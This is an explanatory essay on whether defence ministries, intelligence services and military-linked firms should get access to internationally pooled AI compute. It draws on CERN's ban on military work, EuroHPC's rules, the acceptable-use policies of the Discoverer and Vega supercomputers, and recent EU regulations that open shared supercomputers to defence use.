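# Military and Security-Agency Access to Pooled International AI Compute

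## What is a pooled AI compute facility, and why would armies and security agencies want to use one?

A pooled AI compute facility is a computing centre that several states fund and govern together, sharing its capacity among approved users. *Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Engineers count it in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or arithmetic operations. States have reason to pool it because the largest AI computing centres now cost tens of billions of dollars each. They would have a second reason if a treaty ever limited how much compute each of them could own, because a shared centre might then be the only lawful place to run the largest jobs.

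Deciding who counts as an approved user is difficult. Defence ministries, intelligence services and state-owned firms with military ties do a lot of science and engineering that resembles civilian work, but they also do work that other members of the pool may fear or not want to pay for.

### Counting compute, and capping it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone once they are public. Compute, by contrast, depends on physical chips that an inspector can count, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them. A big cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. For admission rules, the most important property is what the paper calls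 excludability, meaning that an operator can lock a user out of a machine.

Those same properties make it conceivable to set a *global compute cap*, an agreed international limit on how much AI compute states and firms may own or use. No such cap or worldwide compute pool exists. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" more narrowly, for limits built into the hardware on how many chips can be networked together. They list these caps and a joint AI megaproject among their policy options, but say they disagree among themselves about which options would be desirable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would spread access to advanced AI to countries that cannot build it. This and the various calls for a "CERN for AI" remain proposals.

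A cap on how many AI chips each state may own would make shared access more valuable. In an invented example, twenty states sign a treaty under which each may own at most 100,000 top-end AI chips, and together they build a pool of one million. An even split gives each member the equivalent of 50,000 chips running all year, or about 438 million chip-hours. For a state already at its limit, that adds half as much computing power again, which it could not legally get elsewhere. The state gains more if it uses its whole yearly share in three months, because it can then run 200,000 pooled chips at once, twice as many as it may own. Some AI training jobs need a very large number of chips working together for a few months.

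Without a cap, a refusal is mostly an inconvenience, because an air force that the pool turns away can rent chips from a cloud company or ask its parliament for money. Under a cap, the job might not get done, or it might displace other work within the national allowance. The admission rule therefore matters much more under a cap than it does in any shared computing centre running today.

### What a large centre costs

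The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts, according to estimates that the research group Epoch AI makes from satellite images, permits and other evidence. It belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and holds the equivalent of about 1.475 million H100s, Nvidia AI chips that analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's cost at about $35.8 billion as of August 2026, when it was still at 946 megawatts, and projects a cost of $58 billion for a build-out to 1,531 megawatts in early 2027.

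According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These are all outside estimates. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power figures are likely to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a wide margin for setting a treaty limit.

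The purchase price is only part of the cost, because chips go out of date and have to be replaced. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt centre in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. A treaty pool at this scale would therefore need a yearly subscription, and members would argue over it every year. Members who pay will expect their own agencies to get some use of the pool, and for many governments those agencies include the armed forces.

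According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a pool that matched the largest private centre when its members signed the contracts, but took eighteen months to open, would open with about a sixth of the new record capacity. A cap would keep the pool from falling behind like this, if the cap held.

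### The nearest working example

Europe already has a pool of sorts in the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a legal and funding body created in 2018 through which the EU, participating countries and private partners buy supercomputers together. No European country can develop world-class machines alone, according to the European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. A governing board of the public members makes the funding decisions.

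Its flagship is JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich. EuroHPC owns the machine outright and paid half the cost, while the German federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the other half, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) gives the total as €500 million. In November 2026, JUPITER ranked fifth in the TOP500, the standard world ranking of supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

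JUPITER's fifth place in the TOP500 overstates its standing as an AI machine, because the list ranks only machines whose owners submit benchmark results, and most companies with giant AI clusters don't. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing one H100 processor, according to *Reaching JUPITER* by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. Going by Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, that private site is about sixty times larger.

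In broad terms, a national or regional computing centre hosts and operates each machine, and EuroHPC controls part of the running time, from 35% on its mid-sized machines to 50% on larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Research groups answer a call for proposals, reviewers assess the applications, and the winners get time free of charge but must submit a report at the end. It is not unusual for several users to share one machine. Colossus 2 has at least three users, SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, but there the owner picks its customers, whereas in a pool governments have to agree on a rule for who gets access.

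Canada joined the pool in October 2026. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the benefit as "access to a compute power no one can build alone", in BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canada is also building a public AI supercomputer under an $890 million programme. It is free to do both, whereas under a cap on compute, no country would be allowed to build that much alone.

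In a larger next step for EuroHPC, the EU has invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion or more of private investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. EuroHPC and the participating states would jointly buy computing time from the winners. All seven sites together are in the same price range as Colossus 2 alone was last August. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, calls pooled compute one of the most obvious near-term moves for middle powers in AI. He adds that Europe and Canada will still depend on the United States, where companies are building the gigawatt clusters.

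The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) lists researchers, startups, industry and public authorities as the intended users of the gigafactories. A defence ministry is a public authority in the ordinary sense of the term, but the list is too general to serve as a rule for who gets access.

### Three applicants and what they might ask for

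Three kinds of applicant cause the trouble. The jobs below are illustrations, chosen because they are easy to picture.

A **defence ministry** (including its armed services and laboratories) might ask to train a vision model for drones. Its engineers would give the model a large collection of aerial footage in which people have labelled the trucks, tanks and ambulances, and adjust it until it labels new footage correctly. The finished model has to fit on a small chip inside the drone, so training it may take fairly little compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised military AI can pose major risks with little compute, so controlling access to a shared facility, or capping compute, is a poor way to limit this kind of work.

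An **intelligence or security service** might ask to run a language model over intercepted messages to translate them, sort them and pick out the few that an analyst should read. This would use computing power more for running the model on large volumes of text every day than for training it. Secrecy is the obstacle, because few services would willingly put their intercepts on a machine whose staff answer to twenty governments.

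A state-owned firm with military ties might ask for help with an aircraft wing. It would simulate the airflow around thousands of candidate shapes, train a model on the results to predict lift and drag, and use that model to search for a better shape. The wing could end up on an airliner or a military transport, and the early calculations may be much the same for both. Technology with both civilian and military applications is called *dual-use*. AI is itself dual-use, and it is among the eligible fields in a 2026 change that opens EU innovation grants to companies with dual-use products, described in The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. Ho and colleagues name the handling of dual-use technology as a key challenge for their proposed Collaborative, since it might keep the institution from distributing useful systems widely.

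Some armies and security agencies buy the AI they need, but sellers set conditions on its use. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) describes how Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An army that dislikes a supplier's terms can try to train its own large model, but it would need the sort of compute that a pool would hold.

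There is also a serious argument that a sensible army would stay away from the pool. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Code, clouds, satellite* lists AI compute among the layers that European forces must control themselves, because they may depend on allies for things that can be replaced but never for things that can be switched off. A vote or a dispute over fees could switch off a pool governed by many states. If defence planners take that advice, they will keep targeting and intercepts at home and use the pool for computing-heavy work that is less urgent and less secret, such as engineering simulations, large general-purpose models and weather. This is a guess, and it could prove wrong if a tight cap leaves them too little compute at home for the secret work.

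### The user, the purpose and the result

A facility's members can write rules about three things: who is asking, what the project is for, and what happens to the output.

A *user-based bar* is a rule that refuses certain kinds of applicant, such as defence ministries, whatever the project. Staff can apply it by checking the applicant's legal status, which is easy for a ministry but much harder for a company with a defence subsidiary. A *purpose-based bar* refuses projects with certain purposes, whoever applies. Reviewers have to understand the proposal and have some way of knowing that the job users run matches it. A *publication rule* requires users to publish the results of work done at the facility. EuroHPC has a version of this rule in its open-science access, under which users make their results openly available. A publication rule works mainly by deterring applications, because an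 agency that needs to keep its work secret won't apply.

Suppose an air force wants to use its decades of weather records to train a model that predicts violent storms several days ahead. It offers to publish the finished model so that any civil weather service can use it. Weather forecasting is an ordinary use of a shared machine, and EuroHPC JU lists it among the intended uses of JUPITER. A user-based bar would exclude the project because the applicant is an air force, but a purpose-based bar would allow it because storm forecasting is a civilian purpose. The offer to publish the model satisfies the publication rule.

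In the reverse case, a university laboratory with no military funding wants to train a model that identifies armoured vehicles in drone footage, and it too will publish everything. A user-based bar would allow the project, but a purpose-based bar would block it if the reviewers recognised its military use. The project would again meet the publication rule, and every army in the world could download the result. Each bar therefore allows a project that the other blocks, so neither is a stricter version of the other.

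| Project | User-based bar | Purpose-based bar | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force trains a storm-forecasting model and publishes it | Refused | Admitted | Met |
| University trains a model to spot armoured vehicles and publishes it | Admitted | Refused | Met |
| Defence ministry trains a drone-vision model and keeps it secret | Refused | Refused | Broken |
| Intelligence service analyses intercepted text | Refused | Refused, if the rule counts spying as military | Broken |
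| State-owned firm designs an airliner wing and keeps the design | Depends on whether the firm counts as military | Admitted | Broken |

The cases in the last two rows are hard to draft rules for. Many intelligence services are legally civilian bodies, so a bar that names only "military" users and purposes might not cover them. The work on the wing would meet a rule about purpose but not one requiring publication, because aircraft makers keep designs from their competitors. A strict publication rule would therefore exclude a good deal of ordinary industry as well as intelligence services.

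The members also need to define "results." The air force could publish a paper on how well its storm model performs but keep the model itself, which would satisfy a rule that requires publishing "findings" but not one that requires publishing "trained models." The members can also combine rules, so that failing any one of them excludes a project. The storm model would then be excluded even if the air force shared it freely. The founding convention of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, combines a bar on military work with a duty to publish.

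## What does CERN's bar on military work forbid, and how is it applied?

Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The article does not define "military requirements".

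The sentence binds CERN but does not restrict its member states' own weapons programmes. Britain signed nine months after testing an atomic bomb. Article III also lets a member withhold any information whose release it considers harmful to its security. A state could therefore join and keep its weapons laboratories running, provided it did not use CERN for their work.

The treaty's French text differs slightly from the English. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), the Dutch government's printing of the treaty, sets the two side by side. In French, the organisation "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires" (refrains from any activity for military purposes). This wording concerns the aim of the work, whereas the English suggests something an army needs or has asked for.

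That difference could decide whether a compute pool accepts a project. If a university laboratory trains a model to spot armoured vehicles without military funding, a lawyer could argue that the work meets no military requirement, because no army asked for it. It would be harder to argue that the work has no military purpose. The air force's storm-forecasting model does meet a military requirement, since an air force needs weather forecasts, but its purpose is hardly military if every civil weather service can use the forecasts.

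Article II also confines the organisation to a list of activities, mainly building and running particle accelerators, studying cosmic rays and organising cooperation in nuclear research. That list probably keeps armies away as much as the military clause does, since a laboratory that may only study high-energy particles has little to offer them. Every member state must accept any amendment to these provisions in writing, so a single government can block a change.

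### Why the founders added a duty to publish

François de Rose, the French diplomat who chaired the founding conference in 1951, recalled that people feared nuclear science after Hiroshima. De Rose (2014) says in *Origins* that the military use of physics had brought secrecy and cut research centres off from one another, and that CERN's statutes deliberately took the opposite approach. While scientists were still discussing the plan, *Time* reported that the laboratory would publish everything, do no work on atomic bombs, and give European physicists an alternative to the secretive American centres.

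Funding also influenced the choice of field. Kowarski (1961), who directed one of the planning groups, describes the dilemma in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. Atomic energy made governments willing to spend, but it also made them secretive and inclined to work alone. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, which was close enough to uranium fission that success might help national programmes, but far enough away that nobody had to share secrets about bombs or reactors. The field therefore already had little direct military use when the founders barred military work.

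Seifert gives a less idealistic account in a blog post about what a "CERN for AI" could learn from the original. He argues that the United States backed the laboratory partly because a European centre without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and still produce science that Americans could use. He calls the post close to propaganda and does not cite a source for each claim, so it deserves little weight alone, but it is compatible with Kowarski's dilemma.

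The sentence's duty to publish deters anyone who needs secrecy, and its bar on military work also excludes weapons physicists who would be willing to publish. Neither provision controls what readers do with published papers.

### Agreements, background checks and fences

John Ellis, a theoretical physicist at King's College London who spent decades at CERN, says in Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) that, to his knowledge, CERN has always applied the rule strictly, even refusing to work with institutions involved in military research. The collection argues for keeping military work out of civilian laboratories, so Ellis is a sympathetic source.

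About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries carry out most of the science at CERN. Most of them belong to institutes in member states, which accepted the bar when they joined. Other countries sign cooperation agreements that limit the use of results to non-military purposes, and the memoranda for individual experiments and accelerator studies contain similar wording. Individual visitors count as CERN personnel and must follow its code of conduct.

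The promise partners make about how they will use results binds the institutes that sign it, and it presumably gives CERN grounds for ending a partnership. But the results must also be published, so an engineer at a missile factory can read them without signing anything.

Ellis describes two cases without giving names. In the first, he and a CERN director-general visited a research group abroad to discuss working together. The talks were going well until the hosts revealed, while Ellis was briefly out of the room, that they worked on military lasers. The meeting ended soon after he returned. In the second, an institute approached CERN, and the discussion ended when background checks found work on ballistic missiles.

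CERN turned these partners away because of what they did at home, although nobody in either case proposed to build a weapon at CERN. Article II is about the purpose of CERN's own work, but in practice CERN applies it partly as a bar on users based on their other work, which is easier to check than their intentions.

CERN makes an exception for some institutes that carry out military research. According to Ellis, only their civilian groups may take part, and a physical fence across the campus must separate them from the military groups. A large organisation can also separate the two administratively. France's atomic energy commission, for instance, keeps its nuclear-weapons work in a separate directorate, according to Altmann and colleagues. The equivalent for compute would be a separate partition.

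A fence has the advantage that an inspector can check it in an afternoon. But it blocks equipment and visitors more effectively than ideas, and it does not prevent a civilian physicist from later taking a job on the military side.

Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly monitor whether every outside scientist respects the rule. CERN found out in both of the cases he describes, once because the hosts themselves brought it up, so those cases don't show how many partners kept quiet. It is also unclear how the rule works for countries where military and civilian research mix. Altmann and colleagues report that Israel's public universities do both, and Ellis lists Israel among the countries with teams at CERN. He does not say whether all of those teams are properly separated from military colleagues.

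### The antimatter experiments

In the 1980s two Geneva physicists, Gsponer and Hurni, argued in *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)* that CERN had already let weapons researchers in. They were writing about antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons, which only CERN had the machines to collect and slow down. When an antiproton meets ordinary matter, the two annihilate and release a great deal of energy, without the critical mass that a fission bomb requires. They calculated that one microgram of antihydrogen could replace the three to five kilograms of plutonium that set off a hydrogen bomb.

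By their account, scientists from Los Alamos, the American nuclear-weapons laboratory, were working in Geneva in 1986 and planned to capture large quantities of antiprotons. They also write that the US Air Force sponsored the scientist whose team trapped antiprotons there for the first time, for about ten minutes, that July. They report that a RAND Corporation study for the Air Force had concluded that the United States would not need its own antiproton factory in the near future as long as it could bottle European antiprotons and bring them home.

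Both claims about people at CERN rest on Gsponer and Hurni's word. Their one piece of circumstantial evidence is that the Los Alamos physicists withdrew from a conference in Madrid ten days before it opened and gave no convincing explanation. Gsponer and Hurni infer that the American authorities had decided the subject was sensitive. They may be right, but scientists withdraw from conferences for many reasons.

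It is also hard to say what the visitors would have been doing wrong. Their official purpose was fundamental research, and one planned experiment would compare the masses of the proton and the antiproton very precisely. Others would examine how antiprotons behave inside ordinary matter, which interests physicists but also anyone hoping to store antimatter for a weapon. A reviewer could therefore approve the proposal in good faith and still help a weapons programme.

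The danger was remote. By Gsponer and Hurni's figures, making one bomb trigger a day would take ten trillion antiprotons per second, a million times what CERN produced. At CERN's rate, collecting one microgram of antiprotons would have taken about 1,900 years.

Gsponer and Hurni then discuss how CERN's managers read Article II, quoting two speeches from October 1985, when the French atomic energy commission celebrated its fortieth anniversary. Carlo Rubbia, a Nobel laureate expected to become CERN's next director-general, speculated about using antimatter as fuel. He had calculated that a milligram might power a round trip to Mars, and he thought such ideas worth studying. Robert Klapisch, the research director, said that within three or four years CERN could supply up to a billion antiprotons in a bottle to be trucked to another laboratory.

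The speeches are weak proof of a breach, since neither man mentions weapons in the passages quoted and a billion antiprotons weigh less than a hundred-millionth of a microgram. They do suggest that the managers were thinking much more about how to deliver antiprotons than about who might order them. Klapisch said the real question was what people would use them for, but he did not answer it.

If the Los Alamos claim is true, CERN has not always refused institutions that do military research, and Ellis's statement is too strong. A narrower version could still be true, namely that CERN admits civilian-minded groups from anywhere if their project is fundamental research and they publish. But publication also gave anyone access to weapons-related information. Gsponer and Hurni published an estimate of the antimatter needed for a bomb, which they say CERN's results made possible.

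### Why Russian institutes left and Dubna stayed

CERN's best-known recent exclusion had little to do with military research. In December 2023 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024. In *A Science4Peace initiative*, which Ellis also signed, Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024) attack the decision as political. They complain that it denied Russian and Belarusian scientists access to data and equipment they partly owned, such as a detector component made from melted-down Russian navy shells.

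CERN usually enforces Article II institute by institute, asking which ones do military work and whether the groups doing it are separate from the others. In this case, the Council decided by country which institutes had to leave. But it continued to cooperate, under restrictive conditions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. The Council probably made this exception because the Joint Institute is an international organisation, since its physics was not obviously more civilian than that of the institutes that had to leave.

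The exit is much easier to understand as a political sanction than as an application of the military bar. A defender of the Council could stretch "no concern" to cover any partnership with the state institutes of a country at war, and Ali and colleagues themselves mention that the heads of some Russian organisations made statements in favour of the war. But on that reading, CERN would have had to cut ties with quite a few countries since 1954, including several of its own members.

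CERN had excluded a country before, in 1993, when it shut out Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a mandatory UN Security Council decision. Altmann and colleagues object that there was no such mandate this time. That is true, but Russia can veto one. A pool that expelled members only on the Security Council's orders would never expel any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

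Ali and colleagues also ask whether countries will keep contributing money and people to shared projects if other members can remove them partway through. That worry would be greater under a compute cap. A civilian-only rule would not have protected Russian physicists from removal, even though their work was by all accounts civilian.

### The dispute at DESY

Many national laboratories and universities have adopted a rule like CERN's on their own. Germans call it a civil clause, a commitment to do research only for civilian and peaceful ends. The first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin because it had worked on the V2 rocket. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have one, according to Altmann and colleagues. The Science Council of Japan made a similar pledge in 1950 and renewed it in 2017, two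 years after Japan's defence ministry began offering grants to universities.

These clauses are easier to undo than a treaty. Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that bans them and pushes its universities to cooperate with the army. Flanders used to prohibit public funding for military research at civilian institutions, but relaxed the ban in 2018 for work that does not support offensive weapons. A joint committee of Germany's national academy of sciences and its main research funder has also warned that some civil clauses may conflict with the freedom of research in the German constitution.

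DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg whose guiding principles commit it to peaceful research, became the test case. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion about whether that restriction was still appropriate, and by August opponents had started a petition against any change.

Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, describes what the laboratory might lose by taking on military work. Foreign governments would be less likely to help pay for its machines, as Russia did when it covered about 27% of the construction cost of the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser that DESY operates. DESY would have to restrict who could enter, and secrecy would conflict with its tradition of open publication. Some physicists chose the field because it was not military and might leave. Hackers would take more interest in the laboratory. In a war, an enemy could treat it as a legitimate target, and it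 stands in the middle of a large city.

These are predictions from an opponent of the change, and the XFEL example partly undermines them. DESY banned joint publications with scientists at sanctioned Russian and Belarusian institutions while its peaceful-research rule was still in force, so the rule did not protect that collaboration. Restrictions on access seem much more certain, because an institute cannot run secret projects and stay open to everyone. FONAS, the association of German-speaking disarmament researchers, likewise warns that confidentiality duties could shut out foreign researchers.

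Ellis says DESY's partnership with CERN could perhaps continue if DESY fenced off its military research, but he fears this would permanently change the laboratory's character. Glazov would rather governments put any extra military research in dedicated sites away from cities.

Several of these drawbacks would also apply to a compute pool. An enemy would have more reason to attack a centre that trained targeting models than an X-ray laser, and the host country would bear most of that risk for all the members.

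### Did the bar bring in the members?

The main argument for copying CERN is that its ban on military work made wide membership possible. Rivals hesitate to pay for a shared machine that may help arm the other side. A ban backed by open publication reduces that fear, so more countries join and members can afford a bigger machine. Ellis says avoiding any association with military research played a key role in making CERN a global centre. He notes that it has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, from Iran and the United States, and until recently from Russia and Ukraine. Rolf Heuer, then director-general, made a similar claim in a CERN statement for its sixtieth anniversary, crediting the commitments to fundamental research and open results.

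The list of founders gives the argument some support. Overheid.nl lists twelve states at the 1953 conference. Eight were members of NATO, and the other four were neutral Sweden and Switzerland, communist Yugoslavia, and West Germany, which had no army at the time. They probably would not all have joined a laboratory that did weapons research. Speich Chassé explains that the choice of Geneva was closely related to a debate about the neutrality of science and the fear of its military uses. Local communists still forced a referendum against CERN in 1953, but Hof notes that it failed. More than 70% of voters backed the laboratory.

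Other evidence suggests that the bar on military work was not enough by itself to attract members. UNESCO invited its Eastern European members to the 1951 founding conference, and none of them replied, although the founders had been stressing peaceful science for two years. Kowarski attributed CERN's unusually quick start to the ambition of the machine, scientists' role in the planning, and the low cost of the first stage. He did not list the military bar. CERN has also long had machines that physicists could not find elsewhere, and many would have come to use them under almost any rules. The bar was probably necessary for some members, but the record is not enough to separate its effect from the attraction of the accelerator.

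### What carries over to AI compute

Like CERN's founders, most countries need to share the cost of AI computing, as EuroHPC's members have found, and they have more reason to fear arming a rival. But Kowarski's premise that the founders could choose a subject at a safe distance from weapons fails for AI computing, because the chips will run whatever code a user submits and armies want what they can produce. Germany's 2025 coalition agreement, for example, lists artificial intelligence among the technologies to be promoted for the armed forces, according to Altmann and colleagues. A defence ministry that gave up almost nothing by staying out of a proton accelerator would give up a great deal by staying out of the largest computing centre its country could lawfully use, and it would fight the rule or look for ways round it.

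Publishing results also has a different effect in AI. A paper on the Higgs boson has no military use, but the university's vehicle-spotting model would already be most of the military product. For projects like that one, the duty to publish would spread the capability that the bar was supposed to contain.

Military use is also harder to detect on a shared computer than at CERN. CERN's largest experiments each involve up to 4,000 scientists from many countries, who work on the same detector and share its data, so a team with a military purpose would have to hide it from its own colleagues. On a shared computer, a small team can run a job that no other user sees. The operator can record which jobs ran, but the records help only if someone can tell from them what a job was for. Members would also have to trust whoever read the records, which could reveal commercial and military secrets.

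## How do Europe's shared supercomputers keep military work out, and is that changing?

EuroHPC has also restricted military work, though less strictly than CERN. The EU's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC opened the machines to public and private users and required their use to "focus on civilian applications". That wording allows some military work, whereas CERN's rule that it have "no concern" with military requirements allows none.

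The lawmakers also left two deliberate openings. In the preamble, they counted cybersecurity among the civilian applications, even where it "may be of dual use". Under Article 17(9), the EU can request computing time for cases it considers essential for its security and defence, and EuroHPC's executive director must grant it. The same route serves health emergencies, climate services and crises. The article calls this "direct access", which presumably means these users skip the open call and the peer review. An air force can't use the route on its own initiative, because the request has to come from the EU.

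EU law has allowed some defence use since at least 2021, but the terms that each machine's operator makes users accept are worded more strictly.

### Who decides about which hours

EuroHPC's Governing Board controls only the EU's share of a machine's running time. That share is proportional to what the EU paid, up to a maximum of half, and the host country or group of countries gets the rest. Companies that use the EU's share for commercial purposes pay market prices and may take at most 20% of it. If the EU paid half the cost of a large machine, the host side gets 50 of every 100 hours and paying companies get up to 10, leaving at least 40 for researchers, public bodies and companies with eligible innovation projects.

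The civilian focus applied to the use of the whole machine, including the host country's half, but the board sets detailed access rights only for the EU's share. If a host country gave its defence ministry 5% of the national half, that would be 2.5% of the machine, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that the machine's focus had changed.

A host might also do military work of its own. The regulation's criteria for choosing hosts include experience, running costs and the security of the building, but they don't require a host to be a civilian body, so EuroHPC could choose an organisation like France's atomic energy commission, which has a nuclear-weapons directorate.

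The preamble mentions separating EuroHPC's machines from the host's other computers, physically if possible, so that running costs can be verified. This separation could also keep weapons staff off a civilian machine, but it would not determine who holds the administrator passwords or who vets the night-shift staff. EuroHPC and the host would have to address those questions in their hosting agreement.

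### Discoverer's rules, step by step

Discoverer is a EuroHPC machine in Sofia, Bulgaria. A consortium called PetaSC runs it as two clusters, one of ordinary processors and one of GPUs, the chips that most AI work needs. Kolev (2026) set out the current rules in *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* in June, on behalf of PetaSC's support team.

Applicants first describe their project and may not misrepresent its purpose, data or intended results. The jobs they later run and the data they store must match that description, and any material change needs written approval. Staff can then compare a suspicious job with the description.

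Users may not run work on the machine to design, develop or analyse "weapons, military systems, or dual-use applications intended for military end-use". They also may not apply a project's results to military purposes unless the law explicitly allows it and PetaSC gives explicit written permission. Kolev adds that users with a standard type of access should not expect this permission.

Whether dual-use work is allowed depends on its intended purpose. A firm may simulate the airflow over a wing meant for an airliner, but it may not run the same calculation for a military transport. If it later puts the airliner's wing on a military transport, it breaks the ban on military use of results. That ban covers what users do with their results afterward, whereas CERN's Article II covers only CERN's own work.

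This addition matters for the air force's storm-forecasting model. Training a weather model is hardly developing a military system, so the first part of the ban might not cover the project. But the air force could not then use the forecasts to plan its operations, so it would have little reason to apply. The first part could cover the university's model for spotting armoured vehicles, since a strict reviewer might call it an analysis of military systems even with no army involved.

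As at CERN, researchers with free access have to publish, so the ban does not bind their readers.

Read literally, the exception by written authorisation covers only the use of results, so PetaSC could not invoke it to approve weapons design. But PetaSC could sign a project contract that permits something the acceptable use policy forbids, because the contract ranks above the policy where the two conflict. Mandatory law overrides both, so a request from the EU under Article 17(9) would presumably override the ban as well. Anyone copying these rules for a larger pool would need to check the order of precedence first, because it determines when the ban applies.

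Paying companies must also certify, when they get their accounts, that their workloads are purely civilian. PetaSC requires this because companies may keep their results confidential, so it can't rely on publication to deter military work. It may audit them for compliance, but an auditor might not be able to tell a civilian workload from a military one. Researchers don't sign a separate certificate, but they must accept the whole policy before they can log in.

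Once a project is running, PetaSC's staff monitor logs, usage figures and network traffic, and they may read the content of that traffic if they can justify it. They do not routinely look inside users' datasets, and they need a legal reason, a contractual right to audit or a well-founded security concern to do so.

Other users provide a weak extra check. Anyone with a PetaSC account can see the name of every project and how much computing it uses. The list would not reveal what a project was computing, but an intelligence service would hardly want to appear on it. PetaSC may delete the records of individual jobs six months after a project ends, so an investigator who arrives late may find very little.

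The sanctions start with a written warning. PetaSC can also cancel jobs, cut an allocation, lock stored data, or suspend or permanently revoke access. It records confirmed misuse and may count it against later applications from the same group. This is a serious threat to a university laboratory that depends on the machine, but much less so to a ministry that needed it once. None of these sanctions can recover a trained model that the user has already downloaded.

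Kolev's examples of misuse include overloading the accounting database and leaving too much of an allocation unused. Military work counts as misuse only as a general breach of the policy. The operators probably spend far more time on routine problems like an overloaded database than on secret weapons projects.

### Vega's shorter terms

Slovenia's Vega has a simpler rule. Under its *General Terms of Use*, use of the machine "shall have an exclusive focus on civil applications". This is stricter than the "focus" in the 2021 regulation and matches the EU's standard for Horizon Europe, its research-funding programme. But the terms do not define "civil", do not mention weapons or dual-use work, and require no certificate. A company that designs wings for both airliners and military transports could not tell from the terms whether it may use Vega.

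Vega's administrators can inspect more, however, because users agree to let them access their software and data and monitor their network traffic. EuroHPC can close an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach. It may also publish each user's name and organisation, a description of the project, and the amount of computing the project used.

Operators trying to keep military work out of a pool would probably want both Discoverer's definitions and Vega's inspection powers. But the right to open any user's files would put off civilian companies with trade secrets as well as armies.

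### Two regulations in four weeks

On 19 December 2025, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) amended five EU funding laws to bring more EU money to defence and dual-use technology. According to its preamble, the planned AI gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the power of AI in defence technologies.

The law's binding articles are more modest than its preamble, which explains the law but creates no rights. The articles concern the Digital Europe Programme, which supplies about half of the EU's planned contribution to EuroHPC. One adds the deployment and operation of gigafactories to the programme's goals. Another adds defence to the public-interest areas, such as health, education and the courts, that the programme helps to obtain and use supercomputing and AI. A defence ministry can now ask for this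 help on the same footing as a hospital, but the article does not give it an account on any particular machine.

The legislators also made an exception to Horizon Europe's civilian rule for two funding schemes, while the rest of the programme stays civilian. The European Innovation Council Accelerator, which funds young companies with risky technology, may now support products with potential dual uses as long as they also advance civilian uses. A related scheme that buys stakes in growing companies may back critical defence technologies outright. This exception appears to be why EU innovation grants opened to dual-use companies in 2026.

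Four weeks later, the Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, issued *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which gave EuroHPC the legal power to support gigafactories. The regulation also replaced the sentence on who may use the existing supercomputers. The new sentence opens them to public and private users, as the 2021 text did, but no longer mentions civilian applications.

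It isn't clear how much the governments meant by this. The preamble gives no reason. The draft that the Council of the European Union (2025) discussed in late November already had the new wording. A cover note from a day later, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), lists the main changes to the Commission's proposal without mentioning civilian use and reports that no delegation objected to the text. Perhaps the governments thought the phrase was a formality, or perhaps they all wanted it removed and saw no need to discuss it.

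A lawyer could still cite the 2021 preamble, under which use of the machines "should focus on civilian applications". That wording would help a court interpret an unclear rule, but it can't replace a missing one.

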